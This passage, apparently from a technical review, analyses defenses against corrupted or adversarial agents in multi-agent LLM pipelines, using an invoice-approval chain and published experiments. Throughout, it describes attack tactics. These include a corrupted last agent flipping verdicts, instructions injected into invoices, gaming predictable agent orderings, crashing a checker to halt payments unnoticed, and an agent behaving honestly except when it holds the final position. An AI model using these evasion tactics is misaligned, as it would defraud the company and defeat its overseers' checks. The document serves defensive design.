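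If the checker can't change the verdict, the worst case falls from 20 paid forgeries to 4, with no additional false alarms. But a saboteur who wants to stop payments can then do so by corrupting either of two agents. The deterministic test looks best in this table, but a corrupted A5 will get all 20 forgeries paid if the attacker knows the test's rules and sends only forgeries that satisfy them.

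The second checker holds up about 48 more genuine invoices each month. It stops about three more forgeries a month if A5 is corrupted, but only about one every three months if all agents are honest, because the chain and the first checker already catch nearly all of them. If the two checkers make the same errors, the second stops no additional forgeries when A5 is corrupted.

### Disagreement, breakdowns and false alarms

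*Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searches for proofs of an unsolved mathematical problem and accepts a proof only if three models all approve it. Twelve attempts reached this check. In three of them, the Gemini verifier approved a claimed solution that the GPT verifier rejected. With Gemini as the only checker, the system would have announced a solution three times. No expert has judged these proofs, so the unanimity rule may have blocked false solutions or correct ones. The Gemini verifier may also have been lenient because a Gemini model had written 10 of the 12 attempts.

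In 10 of the 12 cases, however, the Claude verifier had returned an error or an unreadable answer, which the software recorded as a rejection. The runs finished normally, so nothing alerted the operators. In the invoice chain, the software should hold the payment if a checker fails to answer, but also record the failure separately from rejections and notify someone. Otherwise an attacker who can make one checker crash can stop all payments without anyone knowing why.

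False alarms depend heavily on how the company instructs the checker. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models notice that a step is missing from a chain of reasoning. Models caught 31% of these omissions with a general instruction and 79% with one that listed the types of error, and in both cases they raised false alarms on 20% of sound chains. With an instruction aimed specifically at omissions, they caught 90% but raised false alarms on 50%. At these rates, switching from the second instruction to the third would let the company catch about two more of its 20 forgeries, but it would also hold up 300 more genuine invoices.

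In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found that five language models often rejected correct programs, and that requiring them to give reasons and propose a fix made misjudgments more frequent. They suggest testing both the original program and the proposed fix before accepting the reviewer's verdict. The Fixer in the MetaGPT experiment also risked rejecting correct programs, but with an honest engineer it changed the pass rates in the table by at most 1.22 points. An unnecessary repair does no harm if the new program also works, but when a checker can only reject, every false alarm delays correct work.

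An attacker can also provoke false alarms, as the false claim of approval did with the Validator tested by Safin and colleagues. They then added an Observer, another call to the same model, to remove such claims before the Validator read the text. This cut the share of safe tasks that were blocked from 49.1% to 7.4%. But because the Validator no longer saw the suspicious claim, it approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, up from none, and only the separate policy check stopped the system from carrying them out.

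## Changing the order in which agents act

The safeguards so far leave every agent in its place, so an attacker who knows the design of the invoice chain also knows that A5 has the last word. The company can make that knowledge less useful by changing the order in which the agents act. There are three ways to do this:

- Software draws a random order for each invoice, and the agents then work as an ordinary chain.
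- Five chains judge the same invoice, each starting with a different agent, and the majority of their final verdicts decides.
- The agents write one answer together, a few sentences at a time, so that each of them gets many turns.

### Which agents can swap places

The five agents in the invoice chain do the same job, so they can act in any order. Specialized agents often cannot swap places. For example, MetaGPT's engineer cannot write the code before the architect has designed the program. If a pipeline has several reviewers in the middle, they can swap places with one another, but the last writer stays last.

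When the roles must keep their order, the company can instead shuffle which supplier's model fills each role, provided that every model is good enough for every role. This helps against a hostile supplier, whose model might be the last writer on one task and a harmless reviewer on the next. It does not help when the corruption comes with the role, because whichever agent opens the outside documents will read the injected instruction, and a tampered role prompt affects any model that runs on it.

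A random order is also a poor choice if the company trusts one agent more than the others. In the relay model with a retention rate of 0.7, a corrupted agent has an average multiplier of 0.55 over all five positions. If a trusted agent always goes last, the average over the other four is 0.44. Bandaru and colleagues similarly had the neutral agent speak first in their main political debate experiments, so that neither partisan could set the tone.

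### What a random order achieves

For a yes-or-no verdict, the relay model's multiplier w can serve as the probability that an agent copies the verdict it receives instead of giving its own. Suppose that honest agents working alone would all reject a certain forged invoice. A corrupted agent at position i of n then gets the invoice paid only if all the later agents copy, which has probability w^(n−i).

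When w = 0.7, a corrupted agent that always goes last flips every verdict. Randomizing the order reduces this to 55% of verdicts on average, and to 33% when w = 0.4. But a corrupted agent that always goes first flips only 24% of verdicts when w = 0.7, so randomizing the order more than doubles the share it flips.

The invented test results from the section on measurement show the same trade-off. With a random order, corrupting any one agent causes 36.8 percentage points of damage, far less than the 90 points caused by corrupting A5 in the fixed order. But if 60% of attacks hit A1, the fixed order is better, with an expected damage of 24.4 points.

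If the order is random, the builder doesn't need to know which position is the worst. This is useful in debates, where the evidence conflicts. Xu and colleagues found that a strong agent had more influence when it spoke first, while *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that outcomes tended to favor later speakers, whether or not they were right. Few designers have used a random order. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies by Motger, Oriol and colleagues, found that agents spoke one at a time in 42.4% of the debate designs, but that researchers rarely controlled the order as an experimental variable.

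A random order protects the company only on average. If an attacker sends 100 forged invoices for €1,000 each, a random order at w = 0.7 limits the loss to about €55,000. But if the attacker sends one invoice for €100,000, the company has a 55% chance of losing the whole amount. A payment that large needs a safeguard that works on every task, such as the permission checks described earlier.

A corrupted agent that can recognize its position can stay honest except when it goes last. It then succeeds with about one forgery in five without leaving suspicious verdicts on the other invoices. The software should therefore give all agents the same prompt and not tell them their position, although the first agent will notice that no agent came before it.

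### Who draws the order

The software that runs the agents should draw the order, because a corrupted agent in charge of the draw would put itself last. The software should use a secure random number generator and draw the order after the content of the invoice is final.

A fixed rotation does not give the same protection, because the attacker can predict it. If A3 goes last on every fifth invoice, the attacker can time the forgery accordingly. Distributed computing has an older scheme of this kind, the rotating coordinator algorithm, in which a different process leads each round. According to *Fault-Tolerant Multiparty Session Types with Global Escape Loops* (2025), it was designed for systems whose members may crash. Unlike an attack, a crash is not timed to exploit the rotation.

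Even if the draw is random, an attacker may be able to influence it in several ways:

- If the software computes the order from the invoice number, the attacker can try different numbers in advance. It takes five tries on average to find one that puts the corrupted agent last.
- If every submission gets a new draw, the attacker can keep resubmitting the invoice. At w = 0.7, five attempts give a 98% chance of at least one payment.
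- If the software restarts a failed run with a new order, a corrupted agent in an early position can return an error until it gets a better place.

The software should therefore keep the same order for retries and for repeated invoices against the same purchase order, and it should record every failed run.

Firms that share no trusted scheduler can choose the order at random by committing to numbers before revealing them. Each of the five firms commits to a number from 0 to 119. After the reveal, the firms add the numbers and divide the sum by 120, and the remainder selects one of the 120 possible orders. As with the coin flips, a refusal to reveal should cancel the payment rather than trigger a new draw. Baton passing would determine only which agent goes last.

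### Voting over rotated chains

In the second design, the five agents run in five chains, each with a different starting agent. The first chain runs from A1 to A5, the next starts with A2 and ends with A1, and so on, so each agent takes every position once. A corrupted agent therefore controls the output of the chain in which it goes last, and it needs two of the other four chains for a majority.

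At a retention rate of w = 0.7, the corrupted agent has probabilities of 0.24, 0.34, 0.49 and 0.70 of flipping those four chains. If the chains fail independently, it flips at least two with probability 0.61. The table gives this probability for other retention rates.

| Retention rate w | Corrupted agent always last | Random order, one chain | Vote over five rotated chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
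| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Model calls | 5 | 5 | 25 |

At w = 0.4, the vote cuts the risk to less than a third of that with a random order. At w = 0.7, it makes the result slightly worse and takes five times as much computation. It stops being better than a single chain in random order at a retention rate of about 0.65. A majority vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely in most of the chains, so it helps only if a corrupted agent would flip the verdict clearly less than half the time in most positions. At w = 0.7, a corrupted agent in the middle position flips it 49% of the time.

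The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the five chains use the same models on the same invoice. If the chains are instead as dependent as possible, a forgery that gets through with the corrupted agent in an early position also gets through with it in any later position. The vote then fails exactly when the chain with the corrupted agent in the middle fails, which has probability 0.49 at w = 0.7 and 0.16 at w = 0.4. Dependence between the chains can therefore make the vote more or less reliable.

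A company that has tested every position can use its results to estimate the benefit of changing the order. In the invented test, a random order would let through an average of 18.4 of the 45 forgeries that the honest chain rejected. A vote over rotated chains would let through about 12 if the chains failed independently.

The five chains can run at the same time, so the company waits about as long as it would for one. But plain rotation has a weakness, because A4 follows A3 in four of the five chains. If A4 is especially easy for A3 to persuade, a corrupted A3 has that advantage in all four. Zhao and colleagues found that retention depends on which model reads which, so five mixed orders in which each agent still takes every position once are safer.

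We found no published experiment on rotating a chain to defend against a corrupted agent, so the figures in this section come from the relay model alone. A corrupted agent also takes part in all five verdicts that go into the vote. When five agents answer independently, it has only one vote, and the process takes five calls, as the next section explains.

### Taking many small turns

The published method closest to voting over rotated chains comes from *The Consensus Trap* (2026). Five agents write one answer, each adding up to 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) before the next one continues. They repeat a fixed cycle until the answer is complete. The full method produces five such texts, each with its own cyclic schedule, and takes the most frequent answer.

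The method is meant for cases where most agents are corrupted. If three of five agents are corrupted and recommend a hotel that is too small, a vote over finished answers will choose it even if the other two detect the problem. In a shared text, one of those two can write that the hotel has too few rooms, and the corrupted agents then have to continue from that sentence.

The experiments used five models and six sets of mathematics and logic problems, with five copies of one model in each group. Each corrupted agent's private prompt either recommended a particular wrong answer or ordered the agent to give it. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the method gained over a plain vote among five independent answers. The last column averages the published results for each model and problem set.

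| Corrupted agents out of five | Wrong answer recommended | Wrong answer commanded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| 2 | +0.2 | −10.8 |
| 3 | +28.0 | +29.3 |
| 4 | +22.2 | +8.7 |

Sharing texts can greatly improve accuracy when most agents are corrupted. With three corrupted copies of Llama-3.3-70B and the milder prompt, accuracy at tracking seven shuffled objects rose from 0.8% with the plain vote to 89.1% with shared texts. Against a single corrupted agent, the method did not improve accuracy on average, and it slightly reduced accuracy when the prompt was a command. The other agents can already outvote one corrupted agent in a plain vote, and sharing a text lets that agent write part of every answer.

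In another test, voting amplified the more likely outcome, as it had in the rotated chains. With three of five Llama-4-Scout agents corrupted by the command, a single shared text was correct 59.27% of the time, and a vote over 40 texts raised accuracy to 72.80%. With four agents corrupted, a single text was correct about 40% of the time, and a vote over 40 texts lowered accuracy by 6.8 points.

*The Consensus Trap* found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between texts that ended with an honest agent's turn and texts that ended with a corrupted agent's turn. The advantage of writing last seems to shrink when the last turn adds only a few words to existing reasoning.

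### What the claim about corrupted majorities assumes

The first of the study's two arguments for the method concerns a limit on voting. Suppose a voting rule uses only the final answers and treats all agents and all answers alike. If it usually picks the right answer when three agents give it and two give a wrong one, it must usually pick the wrong answer when three agents give that one and two give the right one, because swapping the two labels turns one case into the other. A defense against corrupted majorities therefore needs more information than the final answers.

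The second argument gives a condition under which the shared text improves. Let R be the least by which an honest turn reduces the error in the text on average, and D the most by which a corrupted turn increases it on average. A full cycle with c corrupted agents out of five then reduces the expected error if

(5 − c)R > cD

With three corrupted agents, this means 2R > 3D. The condition requires that honest turns help on average whatever state the text is in, and that the text already written limits what a corrupted agent can do. It guarantees only average progress over one cycle, not a correct final answer.

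To test whether real texts behave this way, the researchers followed 160 texts on 32 algebra questions, with three of five Llama-3.3-70B agents corrupted. After each turn, they measured the odds that an honest copy of the model would give the right answer rather than the planted one. Within complete cycles, an average honest turn multiplied these odds by about 1.4, and an average corrupted turn multiplied them by about 0.95. Overall, the cycles moved the texts toward the right answer, though only 57% of individual cycles did. A direct test of whether good earlier text restrains corrupted agents was inconclusive.

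The average effect of these corrupted agents per turn was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They were ordinary models with one misleading sentence in their prompts, and they often continued with sound reasoning. A hostile operator could do much more harm. In the algebra experiment, a text ended as soon as an agent wrote "Final Answer:". A hostile program could write those words and its own answer on its first turn, deciding every text that the honest agents had not yet finished. The researchers did not test this attack, but builders should at least let every other agent respond before the software accepts an answer.

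Turn length also affects accuracy. In a test with groups of three agents, two of them corrupted, accuracy was 9.6% with turns of 10 tokens, 33.8% with 150 or 300, and 32.3% with 500. Very short turns break up the honest agents' reasoning, while long ones let corrupted agents write more at a time.

The extra waiting time can be small when five texts are written in parallel on the company's own servers, and was about 10% in one measurement with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, which reused earlier computations. But each turn is a separate request that includes the whole text so far. In a test with a smaller Mistral model, the method sent 4.5 times as many requests as the plain vote and almost ten times as many input tokens, which can be expensive if a provider charges for them. The models must also be able to continue an unfinished text exactly where another agent stopped.

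### Corrupted reports in a game with a speaking order

Research on games with corrupted players appears relevant to the gap in the evidence about order. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had language models play the Stag Hunt, in which players earn the most if enough of them hunt a stag together, while hunting a hare brings a smaller but safe reward. Players announced their choices in turn. When a corrupted player chose, the software reversed the choice and had the model write a reason for the new one. Later players saw only the reversed choice, which also counted toward the result.

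In the main version, at least three of five players had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed. The table shows how often it succeeded, and how often it would have if the software had counted the players' original choices.

| Corrupted players out of five | Success by original choices | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 12.3% |

Most of the collapse came directly from the reversed choices. If all five players choose the stag and the software reverses four of those choices, only one player still hunts it. The false reports probably also misled some honest players. Honest players were more likely to choose the stag when more of the earlier reports named it, though Liu and colleagues point out that this is only an association.

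The study never varied the speaking order, so it did not measure the effect of order. It only describes how often honest players chose the stag at each position. The software picked the corrupted players at random, though, so they must have spoken at different positions in different runs. Comparing runs in which the single corrupted player spoke first with runs in which it spoke last would give a rough estimate of how much position matters. Almost every hunt with one corrupted player succeeded, so the comparison would have to use the honest players' choices rather than the hunts' outcomes.

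## Giving the answer more than one path

Whatever the order of a chain, one agent always writes last. The company can avoid this by having all five agents judge the invoice separately. Each agent reads the invoice and the purchase order without seeing the other verdicts, and ordinary software counts the answers. This takes five model calls, the same number as the chain, and the agents can work at the same time.

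### Independent answers and a vote

Suppose again that each honest agent is right 80% of the time, the errors are independent, and a corrupted agent always votes for the wrong answer. With three agents, one of them corrupted, the majority is right only if both honest agents are right, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. With five agents, at least three of the four honest ones must be right, which gives the 82% mentioned earlier:

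4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ = 0.82

If all agents are honest, a majority vote of three is right in 90% of cases. With one corrupted agent among the voters, a majority of three is right less often than a single honest agent, and a majority of five is right slightly more often. All three arrangements do better than a chain whose last writer is corrupted, which is never right if that agent always gives the wrong verdict.

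Real errors are rarely independent, because some invoices are harder than others. Suppose four out of five invoices are easy, and each agent judges 95% of them correctly. The rest are hard, and each agent judges 20% of them correctly. Each agent's average accuracy is still 80%, but the errors now tend to fall on the same invoices.

| Voters | Independent errors, all honest | Independent errors, one corrupted | Shared hard cases, all honest | Shared hard cases, one corrupted |
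|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0% | 80.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.0% | 81.5% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% | 81.1% | 79.4% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 90.1% | 80.7% | 80.2% |

When agents find the same cases hard, voting among honest agents barely improves accuracy, and going from three voters to five slightly reduces it. Most agents get a hard invoice wrong, so a larger vote is more likely to pick the wrong answer. A corrupted agent also does less harm on average, because the honest agents either outvote it or would have been wrong anyway.

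That average overstates the protection if the attacker chooses the invoice. On hard invoices, five voters, one of them corrupted, are right in only 2.7% of cases, compared with 20% for a single honest agent. An instruction hidden in the invoice is worse, because all five voters read it.

### Voters from different model families

Using different models is the obvious way to make errors less alike. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested this in debates with three agents. The agents first answered a mathematics or science problem separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own over several rounds. A corrupted agent had instructions to argue confidently for a prepared wrong answer.

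The table shows how often at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer, counting only the problems on which every honest agent had started with the right one.

| Agents | Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | GPT-4.1, mathematics | GPT-4.1, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three honest copies | 13.6% | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| Two honest copies, one corrupted copy | 30.8% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| One honest copy, honest gpt-oss-120b, one corrupted copy | 6.1% | 5.4% | 2.6% |

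Replacing one honest copy with an honest model from another family helped in all three settings, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of ability. In Llama debates without an attacker, adding gpt-oss-120b raised the honest agents' final accuracy from 42% to 71%, so it may have helped only because it was better at math. The last row also counts gpt-oss-120b among the honest agents and includes only problems it had solved at the start, and those problems may have been easier.

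A strong outside model is also a risk if it is the corrupted agent. When gpt-oss-120b was corrupted, the two honest Llama agents finished with only 22% accuracy.

All the losses in the table happened after the agents had read one another's answers. A system that counted only the first answers would have avoided these losses but missed the corrections. Among three honest copies of Llama, the first round of revision corrected a wrong answer in 1.3% of cases and produced a new wrong answer in 11.0%. With gpt-oss-120b in the group, the figures were 27.3% and 14.8%. Discussion therefore seems most useful when one participant knows more than the others. To limit losses and keep the corrections, a company can store the first answers before any exchange and have an employee check invoices on which the majority answer changes.

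### A second route for the evidence

A vote requires several agents that can do the same job. In a pipeline with specialized roles, the company can instead give important material a second route to the agents that need it. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps when messages are lost, late, incomplete or altered by accident.

One study compared three workflows. In the sequential version, a Planner instructs a Worker, whose evidence passes through a Verifier to a Decision agent. The flat version adds a branch that sends the same evidence directly from the Worker to the Decision agent. In the hierarchical version, a Supervisor instructs the Worker and judges its evidence. Across 100 tasks on websites, in software and in office work, the flat version succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for the sequential version and 3.2%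 for the hierarchical one.

The choice of faults explains part of this gap. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment affected the evidence as it left the Worker, on the path that the extra branch bypasses. When a message was lost there, the branch raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points over the sequential version, and when a message was altered, by 42.3 points. When the fault affected the Worker's instructions or the observations it received, the branch changed the success rate by less than 0.7 points, because the Worker then produced damaged evidence or none, and both routes carried the same thing.

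Also, in some tasks, a correct answer counted as a failure if the expected evidence had not reached the Decision agent. This probably made the sequential workflow look worse than a user would have found it.

A smaller experiment added a check that rejected incomplete or inconsistent evidence and requested it again. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded with this check.

| Messages affected by the fault | Sequential | Flat |
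|---|---|---|
| First delivery of the evidence | 18 | 18 |
| First delivery and all repeats | 0 | 18 |
| Every route | 0 | 0 |

How well a second path protects against an attack depends on where the corrupted agent sits relative to the branch. A corrupted Verifier affects only one path, so the Decision agent still receives the original evidence and can compare the two versions. A corrupted Worker can send the same false information down both paths. In the invoice chain, sending A1's summary directly to A5 would help against tampering by A2, A3 or A4, but not against a false summary from A1. Letting A5 open the invoice covers both cases, but neither measure limits what a corrupted A5 can do.

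An agent that has two versions may still not know which one is true. With altered evidence, the flat workflow failed in 3.1% of runs on software tasks but 99.6% on shopping tasks. On a common set of faulted runs, switching to another language model recovered only 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat workflow recovered 19.3% to 27.0%.

### Whether chains are the weakest structure

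The claim that chains are especially fragile comes largely from Huang and colleagues, who compared three structures, each represented by two existing systems. They corrupted one agent in each system, or its messages, and measured how far performance fell on scales from 0 to 100 in programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation.

| Structure | Systems | Corrupted agent | Agent that gives the result | Average loss in points |
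|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | Programmer | Tester | 23.72 |
| Flat, with messages in both directions | Camel, SPP | Assistant or programmer | User agent or assistant | 10.54 |
| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | Debater or solver | Judge or critic | 5.51 |

They attribute the strength of the hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. This is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate that agent's effect because the six systems also differ in their prompts, roles and number of agents. Self-collaboration and SPP were tested only on programming, the task on which corruption did the most damage (22.56 points, against 4.70 for translation). Both hierarchical systems were tested on all four tasks, which may have lowered their average damage.

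Some inserted errors improved the results. MAD, a debate with a judge, gained up to 12.1% on text evaluation, perhaps because an obvious error made the agents recheck the answer. Such gains appeared in Camel, MAD and AgentVerse but in neither linear system, and they offset losses elsewhere in the averages. The paper's conclusion gives the losses for hierarchical systems as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two types of attack, but does not reconcile these figures with the 5.51.

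Two defenses proposed by Huang and colleagues suggest that the pipeline's linear structure was not the main problem. Challenger adds an instruction to every role prompt telling the agent to question what it receives. Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects errors. They tested both on Self-collaboration, a linear pipeline of analyst, programmer and tester.

| | No attack | Sabotaged role prompt | Altered messages |
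|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

With both repairs, the loss for the sabotaged prompt fell from 32.9 points to 1.2, although the system remained linear. The Fixer that McAllister and colleagues placed at the end of their MetaGPT chain had a similar effect. The Challenger is the better repair for security because it recovered more than 80% of the loss by itself and adds no new agent to corrupt. A corrupted Inspector could rewrite every message in the system.

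Structures ranked differently in a study where the threat was harmful user requests rather than a corrupted agent. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested requests for harmful browser actions, harmful programs, and harmful desktop operations. All agents were honest copies of GPT-4o. The table shows how often four specialized agents completed the harmful task, compared with one agent that had all the tools.

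| Structure | Browser (BrowserART) | Programs (RedCode-Gen) | Desktop (OS-Harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, without a coordinator | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The chain was safer than the star in the browser setting but was the riskiest structure in the other two. Hagag and colleagues attribute this to what each agent could see. In the star, a coordinator divided the browser task into single clicks and entries that looked harmless to the agents carrying them out. In the programming chain, the first agent turned the harmful request into a design, which may have looked like an ordinary specification to the next agents.

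The desktop result comes from only 44 tasks, so chain and star differ by three tasks. The model also matters, since GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful programming tasks in any configuration.

The study explicitly excludes corrupted agents, so it doesn't refute the ranking by Huang and colleagues. It does show that a structure's name is a poor guide to its security. Moving from a chain to a star could protect a company from a corrupted programmer but also make the company more likely to carry out a harmful request.

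### Self-Anchored Consensus and r-robustness

Some designs let agents exchange answers but make them discard suspicious ones. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, propose a method called Self-Anchored Consensus for networks without a coordinator. The builder first chooses a limit F, the largest number of unreliable neighbors that any agent may have. The method then works as follows:

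1. Each agent answers the question alone and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbors.
3. It scores every answer it receives, ignoring any confidence the sender claims.
4. Among the neighbors whose answers scored lower than its own, it discards the F with the lowest scores, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and writes a new answer, which may be the same as before.
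6. The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose F is 1 and A1 gives its own "reject" a score of 0.7. Its neighbors' answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, so A1 discards the one that scored 0.2. If the answer that scored 0.9 came from a corrupted agent with a persuasive argument, A1 still keeps it, so the filter depends on accurate scoring.

The network also needs enough links, because each agent may ignore F of its neighbors. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with at least r neighbors outside that group. Self-Anchored Consensus requires the network to be (F + 1)-robust, so it must be 2-robust to tolerate one corrupted agent.

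A ring of five agents fails this test. Let one group be A1 and A2 and the other A3 and A4. The neighbors outside each agent's group are:

- A5 for A1
- A3 for A2
- A2 for A3
- A5 for A4

In a ring of five agents, suppose A1 and A2 favor "pay" while A3 and A4 favor "reject". Each of these four has only one neighbor outside its pair. It can ignore that neighbor and keep listening to its partner, so the two pairs may never agree, even if all five agents are honest. Larger rings fail for the same reason, and an agent at the end of a chain has only one neighbor.

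Seven two-way links are enough to repair the ring of five. Linking A1 and A2 to each other and to the other three agents makes the network 2-robust. The connectivity theorem for agreement without signatures requires eight links, but it guarantees agreement, while r-robustness only ensures that information can still spread after the filtering. Linking all five agents to one another takes ten links and makes the network 3-robust, which is enough for F = 2.

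Lee and colleagues tested only networks that meet their condition, so the experiments don't show how much worse a ring would perform. Most of the tests used four strong honest agents, two weaker honest ones and one adversary over six rounds. On 100 mathematics problems, the majority of honest agents was right in 78% to 79% of cases, compared with 38% to 49% under an earlier method that relies on each agent's stated confidence. The adversary always claimed full confidence, which distorts the earlier method's results but has no effect on the new one. The researchers didn't test an adversary that writes its answer to impress the scorers, which would be a fairer test.

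One experiment with Self-Anchored Consensus supports taking a plain vote on the agents' first answers. Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries on problems from the HMMT mathematics competition, and all four copies solved every problem before the exchange began. A vote at that point would have been right every time, because the four copies were a majority of the seven agents. After six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus, the majority was right in 93.3% of cases, compared with 10.0% for the earlier method.

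The method makes n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds, which is 91 calls here instead of 7. With less capable models, the exchange raised the weaker honest agents' scores on 500 mathematics problems from 42–44% to 55–60%, and the stronger ones gained about three points.

### Combining scores with the geometric median

When the answers are long texts, software can't just count them, but it can combine scores that other agents give them. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe a system that does this without a leader. Several workers answer the same question separately. Each evaluator then gives every answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The evaluators exchange their scores and each calculates the geometric median for every answer, and the system selects the answer with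 the highest result.

The geometric median of a set of points is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. When evaluators score on a single criterion, it is the ordinary median. If four honest evaluators give an answer 70, 75, 80 and 85 points and a corrupted one gives it 0, the average falls to 62, but the median is 75. A corrupted minority can shift the median only within limits, however extreme its scores.

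Jo and Park tested a system with eight honest evaluators and a growing number of corrupted ones. Each corrupted evaluator gave 100 points to a corrupted worker's answer and 0 to all the others. The system chose an honest answer with up to six corrupted evaluators, but chose the corrupted answer with seven.

Based on the published scores, a simple average would have withstood five corrupted evaluators and failed with six, so the geometric median protected against only one more. The eight honest evaluators gave the best answer a total of 710 points and the corrupted answer 181. Each corrupted evaluator adds 100 points to the corrupted answer's total, which brings it to 681 with five of them and 781 with six. This was also an easy case, because the corrupted answers contained advertisements and altered numbers, and honest evaluators marked them down heavily.

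The method protects against dishonest scores but not against poor judgment. In the same example, the honest evaluators scored a wrong answer higher (83.0) than a correct one (80.4). The system answered 71 of 100 test questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two leader-based voting methods. Jo and Park obtained the two lower figures by assuming how good the leader's proposal would be, so those figures are weak evidence of how a plain vote would perform.

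A leaderless design has a clearer advantage in speed. It took about 221 seconds to reach a decision regardless of how many agents were corrupted, whereas systems with a leader must start again each time the leader turns out to be corrupted.

### Credibility scores

If the same agents work together on many tasks, the system can learn which of them to trust. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent with a score such as 0.5 and update it after each task:

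new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

The reward runs from −1 for a bad result to 1 for a good one. The contribution measures how much the agent influenced that result, and η sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.2 and A3 was responsible for half of a wrong decision, its score falls from 0.50 to 0.45. After ten such decisions, it is 0.17. A coordinator, usually a language model, uses the scores when it combines the answers.

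Most of the tests had three adversarial agents and two honest ones. With Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, showing the coordinator the scores raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5%. The gain was similar or larger in many other settings, but accuracy fell by 7 points for a chain of Mistral agents on research questions. Plain majority voting was more accurate than using the scores on the school mathematics problems, even though most of the agents were adversarial. The adversaries in these tests occasionally switched to the correct answer during the discussion, which a more determined attacker might avoid.

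The scores also depend on the judge that assigns the rewards. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini as judge with the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on school mathematics dropped by 54%. On 50 programming problems, even GPT-4o mini was unreliable. A single honest agent solved 32% of them before the discussion and 16% after it, and the credibility scores did not recover the loss.

Slow feedback is the main obstacle to using credibility scores in the invoice chain, because a company may learn that an invoice was forged only when the real supplier complains weeks later. In the meantime, a corrupted agent can earn a high score by judging small invoices correctly and then approve one large forgery. Credibility scores also don't help against injected text, because the agent that reads the forged invoice may have been honest on every earlier one. They work best when a supplier's agent is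 often wrong on tasks with quick and reliable feedback.

### The agent that combines the answers

When several agents give answers, the component that combines them has the most control over the result. Yes-or-no verdicts can be combined with a few lines of code, which no agent can persuade. Merging letters or designs usually requires a language model, and that model writes the final version. This is why the unaligned Synthesizer in Chen and colleagues' hierarchy could do so much more harm than a single unaligned Analyzer. Ebrahimi and colleagues assume that their coordinator is trustworthy. Jo and Park's design avoids the problem better, because an attacker has to corrupt about half of the evaluators.

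The company can also restrict the combining agent to choosing one of the finished answers without editing it. If that agent is the only corrupted one, all the answers it can choose from are honest, but it can still choose a mistaken one. More paths protect the result against a corrupted voter, but they also give a corrupted combining agent more mistakes to choose from. Suppose each honest agent has a 20% chance of approving a certain forgery, independently of the others. The chance that at least one approves it, which lets the corrupted agent pick that verdict, is 49% with three honest agents and 67% with five.

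The table compares the resources needed when five agents answer the question. The third column shows how many calls must run one after another before the result is ready, and the last column covers the case where one agent is corrupted.

| Design | Model calls | Calls in sequence | Agent that can dictate the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 5 | Last writer |
| Independent answers, software counts | 5 | 1 | None |
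| Independent answers, a model merges them | 6 | 2 | Merging agent |
| Independent answers, three evaluators, geometric median | 8 | 2 | None |
| Independent answers, credibility scores | 8 | 2 | Coordinator |
| Self-Anchored Consensus, one round, then a vote | 15 | 3 | None |
| Self-Anchored Consensus, six rounds, then a vote | 65 | 13 | None |

The credibility design includes two judge calls that can run after the result is out. A call also costs more when the agent reads four other answers than when it reads only the invoice, because it processes much more text.

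For the invoice decision, the plain vote costs no more than the chain and is faster, but A3 can't follow up on something A2 noticed, such as a changed digit in the bank account number. Voting is more expensive in a pipeline with specialized roles, because independent answers require several complete pipelines. Three copies of MetaGPT cost about three times as much as one, and if a hostile supplier provides the engineer in all three, it still controls every version of the code.
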